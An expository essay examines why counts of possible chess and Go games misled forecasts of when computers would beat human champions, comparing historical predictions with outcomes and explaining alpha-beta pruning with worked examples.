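# Why search-space size misled forecasts of chess and Go, and what that means for arguments about AI limits and alignment

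## What the counts of chess and Go positions measure

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice or hidden cards. Both allow an enormous number of different games, and for decades many people inferred from that number that computers would play them badly for a long time. Programs now beat the best human players at both. People still use the same reasoning, called the size argument here, to conclude that other tasks are out of reach or far off because they involve so many possibilities. The first step in judging this argument is to establish what the numbers count.

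In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on an 8 × 8 board and wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the king cannot escape. In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. Black goes first, and either player may pass. A connected group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

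### Positions, plies and perfect play

A position is everything a player needs to know to continue the game, which is slightly more than the arrangement on the board. For chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which most later counts go back to, also includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how long ago someone last captured a piece or moved a pawn. In Go, some rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier whole-board arrangement. Under that rule, two identical boards with different histories can have different results with best play, which complicates solving small boards exactly in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026).

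A ply is one move by one player. Chess players count a White ply and the Black reply as one move, so a 40-move game is 80 plies. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go.

Minimax is the rule for choosing a move against an opponent who also looks ahead. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions has a score, with high scores good for White. Black will pick the lowest score in each group of three, which is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore plays the first move and expects +1. In a deeper tree, minimax works backward from the deepest positions to the current one, alternating minimum and maximum in the same way.

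Every chess position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black under best play, whether or not anyone knows which. A machine that could run minimax to the end of every game would find these results exactly instead of estimating them. Solving a game means proving its result, and *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2022) defines three grades of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has proved the result from the opening position, weakly solved when there is also a practical strategy that secures it, and strongly solved when there is such a strategy for every legal position.

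People can play chess well without solving it. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who survey the pieces, after which either one resigns or they agree to a draw. Everyone else, including grandmasters, plays without knowing the result of perfect play and relies on judgement. Shannon's crude mechanical version of judgement was an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing it out. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the same total for the other side. Shannon thought one could probably find a counterexample to any such principle, but the formula only has to be right often enough to be useful.

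### Shannon's two numbers

Shannon took 30 legal moves as typical, using data that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had gathered from master games. A White move and a Black reply then give 30 × 30 = 900 continuations, or about 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs before somebody resigns, so there are roughly (10^3)^40 = 10^120 games. At one game per microsecond, Shannon wrote, a machine would need over 10^90 years for its first move. (The division actually gives about 10^106 years, which hardly helps.)

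Shannon's other number came from a different impractical machine, one that would look up each position in a dictionary. He placed 32 pieces on 64 squares and treated like pieces as interchangeable, which gives 64! / (32! × (8!)^2 × (2!)^6), or roughly 10^43 positions. The formula wrongly includes positions with pawns on the first rank and leaves out every position that follows a capture. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* gives a much better estimate from 2021. The computer scientist John Tromp sampled 2 million candidate positions at random and, with helpers, determined whether a legal game could reach each one.

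The same calculation for Go uses 250 legal moves per turn and a game of 150 plies, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360, possible games. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, about 1.7 × 10^172. Most of these are illegal because they contain a group with no empty neighbour, which should have been removed from the board. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) presents a way to count the legal positions without listing them. Tromp's *The Number of Legal Go Positions* gives the exact total, a 171-digit number that is about 2 × 10^170, or 1.2% of all arrangements.

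Games outnumber positions because many orders of play lead to the same position. If each side in chess makes five moves that do not interfere with one another, those moves can be played in 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders, all ending in the same position. After the first five moves by each side in chess, there are about 69 trillion possible games but only 85 billion possible positions. In Go, ignoring captures, a position with 75 stones of each colour can arise in as many as 75! × 75! orders, about 6 × 10^218.

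Which count matters depends on the method. A minimax program that plays out every line and stores nothing does work in proportion to the number of games. Working backward from finished positions and storing each result once takes work and memory in proportion to the number of positions. So 10^120 measures the work of solving chess by the first method, though the second is also infeasible because nobody can store 10^44 positions.

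Hsu lists two counts for several games, as powers of ten. The first column is the state-space complexity, which is the number of legal positions. The second is the game-tree complexity, which is the number of lines of play, approximately b^d for a game with branching factor b and a length of d plies.

| Game | Positions (power of ten) | Lines of play (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 21 | 31 |
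| Othello | 28 | 58 |
| Chess | 46 | 123 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 71 | 226 |
| Go | 172 | 360 |

These figures are less exact than they look. The 10^172 for Go includes illegal arrangements, and the 10^46 for chess is more than ten times Tromp's estimate. The 10^123 for chess is 35^80, which assumes 35 moves per turn; Shannon assumed 30 and rounded. Game length matters most. If an average game of Go lasts 211 plies rather than 150, 10^360 becomes 10^506. These game counts also cover only games of typical length. The number of legal Go games of any length is more than a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, according to American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (2016).

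Neither column ranks games by difficulty. Go-moku, or five in a row on a 15 × 15 board, has 10^105 positions on Hsu's list, far more than chess, but Allis solved it in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994).

### From a count to a date

To get from a count to a forecast, the size argument needs four steps.

1. A game with branching factor b and a typical length of d plies has about b^d lines of play.
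2. Strong play requires a program to examine some fixed share s of those lines.
3. Computing speed grows at a known rate, say one doubling every T years.
4. Strong play therefore arrives when machines can examine s × b^d lines in the time allowed for a move.

If a machine can examine N lines per move today and its speed doubles every T years, the wait until it can examine a fraction s of all b^d lines is T × log2(s × b^d / N) years. At one line per microsecond and three minutes a move, N is about 2 × 10^8. If speed doubles every two years and s is 1, the wait is about 740 years for chess and 2,300 for Go. If s is 10^-100, the wait for chess falls to under 80 years. The forecast depends heavily on s, and the count contains no information about it. One can work out b from the rules and d from tournament records, and estimate T from the history of hardware, but choosing s requires a claim about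 what good play consists of.

Shannon rejected step 2, although people cite the 10^120 to support it. Straight after giving the two counts, he set aside perfect chess as impractical and merely legal chess as trivial, and aimed for "a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player". The two extremes are far apart. Shannon played a few games against a strategy of random legal moves and generally won in four or five moves. He put the chance of random play beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then world champion, at around 10^-75. In the previous century, Edgar Allan Poe had missed the distinction between perfect and skilful play when writing about a touring chess "automaton". Poe reasoned that a human must be operating the machine because it sometimes lost. There was a man inside, but the argument was bad because it assumed that a machine that always wins is no harder to build than one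 that sometimes does.

Shannon's type A program avoids searching the whole tree by stopping early. It follows every variation three moves deep for each side, scores the resulting positions with the evaluation function, and applies minimax to the scores. This takes about 10^9 evaluations per move, or some sixteen minutes at one per microsecond. Shannon expected such a program to play weakly because it spends most of its effort on pointless lines and may stop in the middle of an exchange, when it seems to have won a queen but the opponent is about to win the material back.

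As a remedy, a Type B program uses a simple test to check whether a position is quiet enough to score. If it isn't, the program keeps calculating, to a limit of perhaps ten moves. A second function selects the moves worth exploring, with checks, captures and attacks rated near the top. The standard rises with depth, so the program follows fewer and fewer side lines.

Human players provided the evidence that so much selection need not ruin the play. De Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move. In the session Shannon describes, the master looked at sixteen variations, none deeper than four and a half moves, and 44 positions in all. Shannon wrote that "a little selection goes a long way" when the possibilities multiply by a thousand with every move. He believed type B would play "a fairly strong game", but he had no running program to prove it. Programmers later found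 alpha-beta pruning, which skips most of the tree without changing the chosen move.

A game with a huge number of positions can still be easy to play perfectly. In a 2006 note in the mathematics magazine Plus, Aviezri Fraenkel of the Weizmann Institute objected to articles that explained the difficulty of chess by its astronomical number of moves. Fraenkel's counterexample was nim, in which players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last token wins. Writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, shows who is winning. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. With 140 piles of up to 140 tokens there are 141^140 positions, about 10^301, and a computer finds the right move in seconds.

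In an expanded version of the note for the *ICGA Journal*, Fraenkel (2006) thought chess was unlikely to have an undiscovered trick like that, but for a reason that does not depend on the count.

### What the complexity proofs cover

That reason comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size n of the instance. Polynomial growth, such as n^2, is manageable, but exponential growth, such as 2^n, soon becomes unmanageable. For n = 299, n^2 is 89,401, while 2^n is larger than the estimated number of particles in the observable universe.

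Theorists usually measure the worst case, meaning the longest time an algorithm takes on any instance of size n. The average case is the time it takes on the instances people usually meet, so it depends on where those instances come from. The two can differ greatly. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as it can with a filled-in sudoku grid. A problem is NP-hard if one can quickly translate every problem in NP into it, so a fast general method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such a method. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so an NP-hard problem may be easy on nearly every instance that comes up in practice.

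The results for chess and Go are stronger than NP-hardness, but they apply to versions of the games on n × n boards of any size. According to the chronology in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018), Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and checkers in 1984. This means that an algorithm can decide who wins from a given position in exponential time, and that every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, call this one of the few types of true lower bound in the field.

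An earlier, weaker theorem shows what hard instances look like. In *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard*, Lichtenstein and Sipser took logical formulas of the form "there is a value of a such that for every value of b ..." and built, for each one, a Go position that Black can win exactly when the formula is true. The outcome depends on a huge white group that is almost surrounded. Its only way out is a gap leading into a network of narrow channels, where the players' choices at the junctions represent the choices of a and b. Anyone who could always tell who wins from a given Go position could therefore evaluate every such formula. Go players will hardly ever face such a position, but the theorem still holds because a worst-case result needs only one family of hard positions.

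These results describe how difficulty grows with board size, so they don't imply a running time for the ordinary 8 × 8 or 19 × 19 board. A fixed board has finitely many positions, and in principle a large enough table could hold the right move for each, as Lichtenstein and Sipser pointed out for Go. They added that their result has no a priori bearing on best play from an empty board. The chess theorem likewise concerns arbitrary positions, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. The results also depend on the rules. Robson's proof is for Go under Japanese rules, and *Go Complexities* surveys variants for which the answer changes or remains open.

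The theorems are also about determining the winner with certainty in every position. A program that finds a good move in almost every position it encounters, and blunders in the rest, does not contradict them.

They still have some relevance to real boards, though. A contributor to the thread *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, pointed to chess endgames that computers have solved exactly and whose correct solutions "seem to defy explanation in conceptual terms". That suggests perfect play has no neat description even at 8 × 8, which fits Fraenkel's guess that chess has no hidden formula, though he allowed that one might exist that somehow exploits the number 8. The number of positions can't settle whether such a formula exists. A game as hard as generalised chess must have a huge number of positions, but so does nim,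 which has a simple formula for perfect play. Fraenkel held that no algorithm could ever play n × n chess perfectly in reasonable time, but in the same note he expected ordinary chess programs to go on to beat more world champions.

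## Chess and Go forecasts and how they turned out

Few of the people who forecast when computers would beat the best human players at chess or Go said what share of the possible games a program would have to examine. They based their forecasts on the size of the game tree, the difficulty of judging a position, graphs of programs' past strength, or their own wins against the programs. Two matches provide dates for checking these forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016.

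A match win does not prove that a machine is better than every human, and stricter tests give slightly later dates. By the ratings in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts), the best machine passed the best human in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

### Chess

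The most famous forecast was far too early. In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, which they published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell based this on existing programs and a theory of heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when no complete procedure is available. One program used heuristics to find proofs in logic, another played fair checkers, and several could handle "the rudiments of chess". They admitted that successful examples were still very few.

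They were right that a good player can ignore nearly all of the tree, but wrong to expect that people could soon write down the rules for choosing which part to look at. According to *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), by Deep Blue co-designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, programs that tried to pick out sensible lines as humans do made little headway from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. He is not the Tsan-sheng Hsu who compiled the table of game sizes.

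The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the forecast two years before its deadline. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reported that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice and had not improved since. Dreyfus argued that chess has too many branches for a program to search deeply, whereas in checkers forced captures and blocked pieces let a program look as many as twenty moves ahead. Every chess heuristic so far, he said, had either thrown away good moves or left the tree too big. He put nim and checkers in one class of problems and chess and Go in another, and held that the difference in degree "turns out in practice to be a difference in kind".

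Dreyfus thought human players avoid the combinatorial explosion because they "zero in" on a promising part of the board before calculating, and that digital computers could not do this. He also argued that a program would need either a crude or a circular definition of when a piece is in danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking, who is ahead and what stage the game has reached, and some of those factors depend on which pieces are in danger.

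Dreyfus named no date. He was right about Simon's deadline and about how badly programs then played, though *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Feng-hsiung Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that a program called MacHack-6 reached the standard of an average tournament player within about a year. His argument failed because it assumed that a machine had to reproduce the human skill to get the human result. Deep Blue scored 200 million positions a second, using an evaluation function that Hsu thought was probably no better than a middling amateur's judgement of a single position. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's account of why machines could play checkers but not chess.

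Papert also bet on the question. At a party during a 1968 workshop on machine intelligence, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a casual game. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, more than half his annual salary of £895, and the workshop's organiser, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy told Newborn (2006), in *Oral History of David Levy*, that Papert thought five years would be enough but accepted ten and bet another £250. A chess programmer, Ed Kozdrowicki, added £250, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

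Levy's reasons were informal. He thought McCarthy did not realise "how much there is in chess", and a few weeks earlier he had easily beaten one of the better-known programs. Levy won the bet, which ran to the end of August 1978, and then won a second one covering five more years. *ComputerChess History* records that he lost all four games of a match against a computer in December 1989. His judgement held for a decade and a half, but winning the bets did not support the idea that chess was too big for machines, because he had only needed the programs to stay weak until the deadline.

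By the 1980s forecasters could work from measurements. Chess players have numerical ratings, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. Programmers had found that each extra ply of search added roughly 200 points to a program's rating. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply took about six times as much computing, so forecasters could use the expected growth in hardware speed to estimate when programs would reach a given rating.

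*When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986) extended such a graph. Levy later recalled that it gave 1997, but a newsgroup post, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), summarises a book he co-wrote in which the graph gives 1994. Both dates are close to the actual one, 1997. The post also lists guesses from 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 computer championship. Their average was 2005, excluding at least one answer of "never", and the median was about 2000. Levy himself guessed 2014, which was much further off than the date from his graph.

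Other forecasts from the same period were also too early. Hans Berliner, a leading chess programmer, said in 1989 that a machine would outplay the champion within four years (Keene, 1989, *Computer slayer*). Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues expected their next machine to play its first game in 1992, to examine about a billion positions a second, and perhaps to be stronger than any human. Deep Blue won in 1997, with a sustained speed of 200 million positions a second.

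The likely reason is that extra speed added fewer rating points at high ratings. A gain of 200 points for a sixfold increase in computing works out to about 77 points per doubling, but Robinson (1995) extrapolated from earlier experiments to only about 40 points per doubling above a rating of 2500. Hsu's team had a machine rated 2552 and planned to make it 1,000 times faster, which is about ten doublings. At 77 points per doubling, the machine would reach a rating over 3300. At 40, it would reach about 2950, barely above the champion's level of around 2900. Robinson also gave a warning about the computer scientists who had lost their bets to Levy.

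Some experts revised their forecasts in the wrong direction. In the 1989 poll, Robert Hyatt, author of the champion program Cray Blitz, guessed that a computer would beat the world champion in 2000. By 1993 he expected it to happen between 2010 and 2020. His reason was the difficulty of evaluating an isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn in its way and no friendly pawn beside it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes cannot be defended. Hyatt could usually tell which, but the program could not search deeply enough to find out. The weakness was real, but Deep Blue still beat Kasparov in 1997.

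### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat all existing programs after a few months. The article also cited the size of the game tree and the lack of any simple way to score a position.

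The article's figures for the search tree do not support a forecast of a century. Looking 14 plies ahead with about 200 moves per position gives 200^14 lines. Pruning cuts that to about 10^16, which a machine as fast as Deep Blue would take a year and a half to examine. Reducing that time to three minutes takes about 18 doublings of speed. At one doubling every 18 months, that is 27 years, so the search would have become practical around 2024. The article does not make this calculation. If scoring a Go position takes 100 times as long as scoring a chess position, the date moves to about 2034.

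The lack of a good score was the more serious obstacle, because a deep search is of little use if the program cannot score the final positions accurately. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Taiwan's Ing foundation offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, but the prize expired in 2000 without a winner. In a 2016 article carried by the Deccan Herald, Hut told the same reporter, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction".

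By then, Levy had been predicting for years that Go programs would reach the champion's level around 2035. He explained why in *The Games Computers Play*, written for HuffPost UK just before the Lee match. Go has 361 possible first moves, while chess has 20. Strong Go players also often cannot say why a move is good, except that one side's stones have "better shape", and Levy had reasoned that programmers could not copy judgement that experts could not explain. He conceded the error and described how AlphaGo had learned from a huge collection of positions and master moves, so nobody had to put the experts' judgement into words.

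The clearest argument about Go from the size of its search space came from Bob Myers, who ran a website about the game. In a 2006 article carried by the Taipei Times, he estimated that scoring a Go position was at best 100 times slower than scoring a chess position and that Go's branching factor was four times greater. He concluded that a chess-style program for Go would need 10^27 times as much computing. If computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would get there "sometime in the 22nd century". The newspaper dropped the superscript and printed 10^27 as "1,027", an increase that would take only ten doublings, or until 2021.

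Reaching the intended figure would take about 90 doublings, or 135 years, which gives a date of about 2140. Myers did not say how deep the search was to go, but if 100 × 4^d is 10^27, then d is about 41 plies. No chess program examined every line to anything like that depth. Deep Blue typically searched all variations to 12 plies and only selected ones further.

The table below recalculates Myers's forecast using his two ratios, hardware growth rate and starting year, but with Deep Blue's search depth of 12 plies. Ideal alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of lines searched to its square root, so the penalty for Go's larger branching factor falls from 4^12 to 4^6. Feng-hsiung Hsu thought that adding null-move pruning roughly took the square root again.

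| Search | Extra computing compared with chess | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers's figure | 10^27 | 90 | about 2140 |
| 12 plies, no pruning | 100 × 4^12, about 1.7 billion | 31 | about 2052 |
| 12 plies, ideal alpha-beta pruning | 100 × 4^6, about 410,000 | 19 | about 2034 |
| 12 plies, with null-move pruning as well | 100 × 4^3 = 6,400 | 13 | about 2025 |

So the forecast can move by more than a century while the game stays the same. The branching ratio matters much less. Raising it from 4 to 7, which is closer to the ratio of the usual counts (250 for Go and 35 for chess), moves the 2034 date to about 2041. All of these dates are too late because they assume that a Go program must work like a chess program, with a slow handwritten evaluation and a search of every line to a fixed depth, and AlphaGo used neither.

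A year after Myers, Feng-hsiung Hsu used much the same facts to predict a champion-level Go machine within ten years. With both kinds of pruning, he argued, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could already search 12 plies of Go. Scoring the final positions was harder, because a program might have to examine 1,000 to 1,000,000 further positions to decide whether one group of stones would survive. With ten such groups affecting one another, the number could grow to a million to the tenth power. Hsu proposed storing the result for each group and recalculating it only when something relevant on the board changed. If that worked, each evaluation might require fewer than a million positions.

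He then looked for a million-fold increase in speed. He expected a factor of 100 from a modern single-chip design, at least another 100 from running 480 of the chips together, and another 100 from ten years of hardware progress.

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, almost exactly on Hsu's schedule. But it combined sampled continuations with neural networks, which are programs trained on examples, rather than using the exhaustive search Hsu had in mind. The weak point in Hsu's plan was the stored results, which he described only as conceivable, and nobody built the full machine to test it. The accuracy of his date was therefore partly luck. Even so, his estimate was much better reasoned than Myers's, because it counted the pruning that programmers already had and allowed for buying many chips instead of waiting for one chip to get faster.

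Specialists in computer games made more modest predictions, looking ten years ahead. *Games solved* (Tsan-sheng Hsu, 2013) reproduces two sets. In 1990 Victor Allis and colleagues predicted that by 2000 chess programs would equal the world champion and programs for full-size Go would play at amateur level. In 2000 Jaap van den Herik and colleagues predicted that by 2010 chess programs would be better than any human and Go programs would still play at amateur level. All four predictions were right, although "amateur" covers everyone from beginners to players close to professional strength. The second group also wrongly expected someone to solve Othello by 2010. The lists give no reasons, so the predictions cannot be credited to any one argument.

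Experts disagreed in the years just before AlphaGo. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that beating the best humans might take ten years. His estimate became the standard evidence that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early, but Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous survey supporting that impression. In 2015, Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, who developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when Go programs would become superhuman. Bowling predicted it would take at most five years.

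In 2016, after the Lee match, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only about as many games as a human plays in a lifetime. The median answer was about 17 years, or the early 2030s. The survey is sometimes cited as another failed Go forecast, but it concerned how efficiently programs learn, and the predicted date has not yet come.

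### Arimaa and Havannah

People also offered prizes for computer wins at games where they expected the large number of possible moves to keep humans ahead for longer. After Kasparov's defeat, the computer engineer Omar Syed designed Arimaa to be playable with an ordinary chess set but hard for programs. Each turn consists of up to four steps, so an average position has about 17,000 possible turns. Syed offered $10,000 for a program running on ordinary hardware that could beat three strong human players by 2020. David Wu's program Sharp won the prize in 2015 by taking seven of nine games.

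Sharp used alpha-beta search, the same basic method as chess programs, and relied on a ranking of moves learned from expert games to ignore most of the 17,000 possible turns. That number also makes the game look harder to search than it is, because it counts combinations of four steps, with about 11 choices for each step.

In 2002, Christian Freeling, the inventor of the connection game Havannah, offered €1,000 to anyone whose program could beat him in even one game out of ten by 2012. The challenge used the larger hexagonal board, which has 271 cells. Programs based on Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on moves that have done well in sampled continuations, won the prize in October 2012.

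### The forecasts compared

The table lists the main forecasts by date. "Experience" means the forecaster's own impression of how strong the programs were.

| Forecaster and year | Rested on | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Early success with heuristics | Chess champion by 1967 | 1997, 30 years late |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Tree size and evaluation | No date; chess needs human abilities | Wrong by 1997 |
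| David Levy, 1968 | Experience | No program beats him by 1978 | Right |
| Levy, 1986 | Measured trend | Chess champion in 1994 or 1997 | 1997 |
| Victor Allis and colleagues, 1990 | No reason given | By 2000, champion-level chess and amateur Go | Right |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Measured trend | Possibly stronger than any human at chess from 1992 | 1997 |
| David Levy, from the mid-1990s | Tree size and evaluation | Go champion about 2035 | 2016, 19 years early |
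| Piet Hut, 1997 | Experience | Go in perhaps 100 years or more | 2016, about 80 years early |
| Jaap van den Herik and colleagues, 2000 | No reason given | By 2010, superhuman chess and amateur Go | Right |
| Omar Syed, 2002 | Tree size | Arimaa prize safe for years; offer open to 2020 | Won in 2015 |
| Christian Freeling, 2002 | Tree size | No program wins a game of Havannah against him by 2012 | Lost in 2012 |
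| Bob Myers, 2006 | Tree size and evaluation | Chess-style Go in the 22nd century | 2016, by another method |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, 2007 | Tree size after pruning, plus hardware trend | Go champion by 2017 | 2016–2017, by another method |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Measured trend | Superhuman Go in 2015 | 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014 | Expert judgement | Go in about ten years | 2016, about eight years early |
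| Katja Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Survey of researchers | Go on a human's number of games by the early 2030s | Not yet due |

Forecasts based on measured playing strength missed by five years at most. Those based on the unpruned game tree put the date too late, often by decades. This comparison slightly favors the playing-strength forecasts, because Yamashita was looking only a few years ahead, while Hut spoke 19 years before the Lee match. But Levy's graph and Myers's estimate were both made about ten or eleven years before the event they concerned, and Levy's was within three years while Myers's was off by more than a century.

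Forecasters who extended the trend in programs' ratings didn't have to guess what share of the game tree matters, because a rating already reflects whatever pruning, evaluation and hardware programmers have managed to combine. But the trend shows only the progress programmers made with the money and machines they had.

### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Go programs improved quickly in the years before AlphaGo. In 2008 one beat a professional with an eight-stone handicap, which meant it started with eight stones on the board. In 2012 the program Zen beat another professional with a five-stone handicap and then with a four-stone one, according to Hsu. A straight line through the eight-stone and four-stone wins reaches an even game in 2016. Two wins against different opponents are weak evidence for a forecast, but they give little reason to think machines were decades away from winning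 even games.

Just before the Lee match, Brundage examined AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs more carefully. AlphaGo had just beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and the published chart showed it well above Crazy Stone and Zen, but the programs ran on very different machines. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which are suited to running neural networks. Brundage found no earlier program with more than about 36 ordinary processors, and the only one known to use graphics processors, from Facebook, had at most 64. The smallest AlphaGo in the comparison, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength.

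DeepMind also had a large collection of recorded games and a team of 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook. Other programs had begun to improve with neural networks too, and Facebook's had risen two or three amateur grades in a few months. Given this, Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend in reported strength, but it was unclear to him whether it was ahead of a trend properly adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

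The adjustment is easier to make in hindsight. Someone extending the graph in 2013 would have had to guess that a large company would put so much money and staff into Go. Yamashita's 2011 forecast missed by only a year, but progress on the main online Go server then slowed, and Brundage suspected that anyone redoing the calculation in 2015 would have chosen a later date. That date still would not have been a century away, as Hut's was, and Brundage doubted it would have been even ten years away.

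Brundage ended by forecasting AlphaGo's rating for the Lee match. DeepMind had measured how the rating rose with extra processors at two seconds per move. Brundage extended that trend to the equivalent of five minutes per move, roughly what the match would allow, and assumed that extra computing would keep raising the rating at the same rate. This gave a rating of about 3500, which was Lee's level, without counting any improvement to the program since the Fan Hui match. AlphaGo won four of the five games against Lee.

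## How programs search a small part of the tree

Chess programs avoid most of the search by skipping moves that are provably irrelevant. Deep Blue beat Kasparov using this method, but the same method produced weak Go programs, which improved quickly only after programmers turned to sampling lines of play. In both games, programs examine a tiny share of the possible lines.

### Alpha-beta pruning on eight positions

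Suppose White has two moves, A and B. Black has two replies to each, and White then chooses between two final positions. The scores below come from an example in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986). High scores are good for White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Final positions open to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 |

The program works down the table. After A1, White would choose 5, so A is worth at most 5, because Black can always reply A1. The first position after A2 scores 6, so White would get at least 6 there. Black will therefore prefer A1 whatever the other position is worth, and the program never looks at the 1. Move A is worth exactly 5. White gets 9 after B1 but only 3 after B2, so Black would answer B with B2. White therefore plays A. The program has looked at seven of the eight positions and reached the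 same decision as minimax.

The name alpha-beta comes from two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the best score White is already sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. Once a position's score falls outside those bounds, its remaining moves cannot affect which move the program chooses.

The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. If it had tried B2 before B1, it would have found that Black can hold B to 3. White already has 5 from A, so the program could have dropped B without looking at the 9 and the 7. It would have evaluated five positions in total, the minimum for a tree of this shape.

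In a tree with b moves in each position and an even depth of d plies, proving that White can get at least a certain score requires checking one good move at each White turn and every reply at each Black turn, which comes to b^(d/2) final positions. Proving that Black can hold White to that score requires another b^(d/2). The two sets share only the line where both sides play their best moves, so the minimum total is b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1. For odd d, one exponent rounds up and the other rounds down, which gives 2^2 + 2^1 − 1 = 5 in the example. The Chess Programming Wiki credits the formula to Michael Levin in 1961.

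With 35 moves in each position, a search of eight plies has 35^8 final positions, or about 2.25 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta examines only 3,001,249 of them. At one position per microsecond, that takes about three seconds, compared with 26 days for the full search.

If the program always tries the worst move first, alpha-beta saves no work. But a bad guess about the order only slows the search, because the program still returns the minimax answer. Alpha-beta never discards a good move, which answers half of Dreyfus's 1965 complaint about chess heuristics, and the method was already known when he made that complaint. Marsland dates the idea to a 1958 paper by Newell, Shaw and Simon, and reports that others trace it to John McCarthy's group at MIT.

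Even in the best case, alpha-beta's work grows exponentially, by a factor of about 6 (the square root of 35) for each extra ply. Searching an 80-ply game to the end would require examining about 10^62 final positions, so solving chess remains out of reach. But alpha-beta roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look before it has to stop and apply its evaluation function.

### Finding good moves first

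Because move order matters so much, programmers looked for quick ways to guess the best move. The simplest rule is to try captures first, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, because a capture often refutes a bad move. Another is to remember which moves recently caused a cut-off and try them early in similar positions.

A transposition table stores the score and best move from each search in memory. When the program reaches the same position by another order of moves, it reuses the score if the stored search was deep enough. Otherwise it tries the stored move first. To make lookups fast, most programs use Albert Zobrist's scheme, which gives each kind of piece on each square its own random number, 768 in all, and combines the numbers for a position into a single key. When a piece moves, the program removes one number from the key and adds another.

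Iterative deepening means searching one ply deep, then two, then three, and so on until time runs out. Each search repeats the previous one but also supplies a good move order for the next. Early experimenters were surprised to find that the whole series often took less time than a single deep search. Marsland measured an average overhead of only 5% even without tables.

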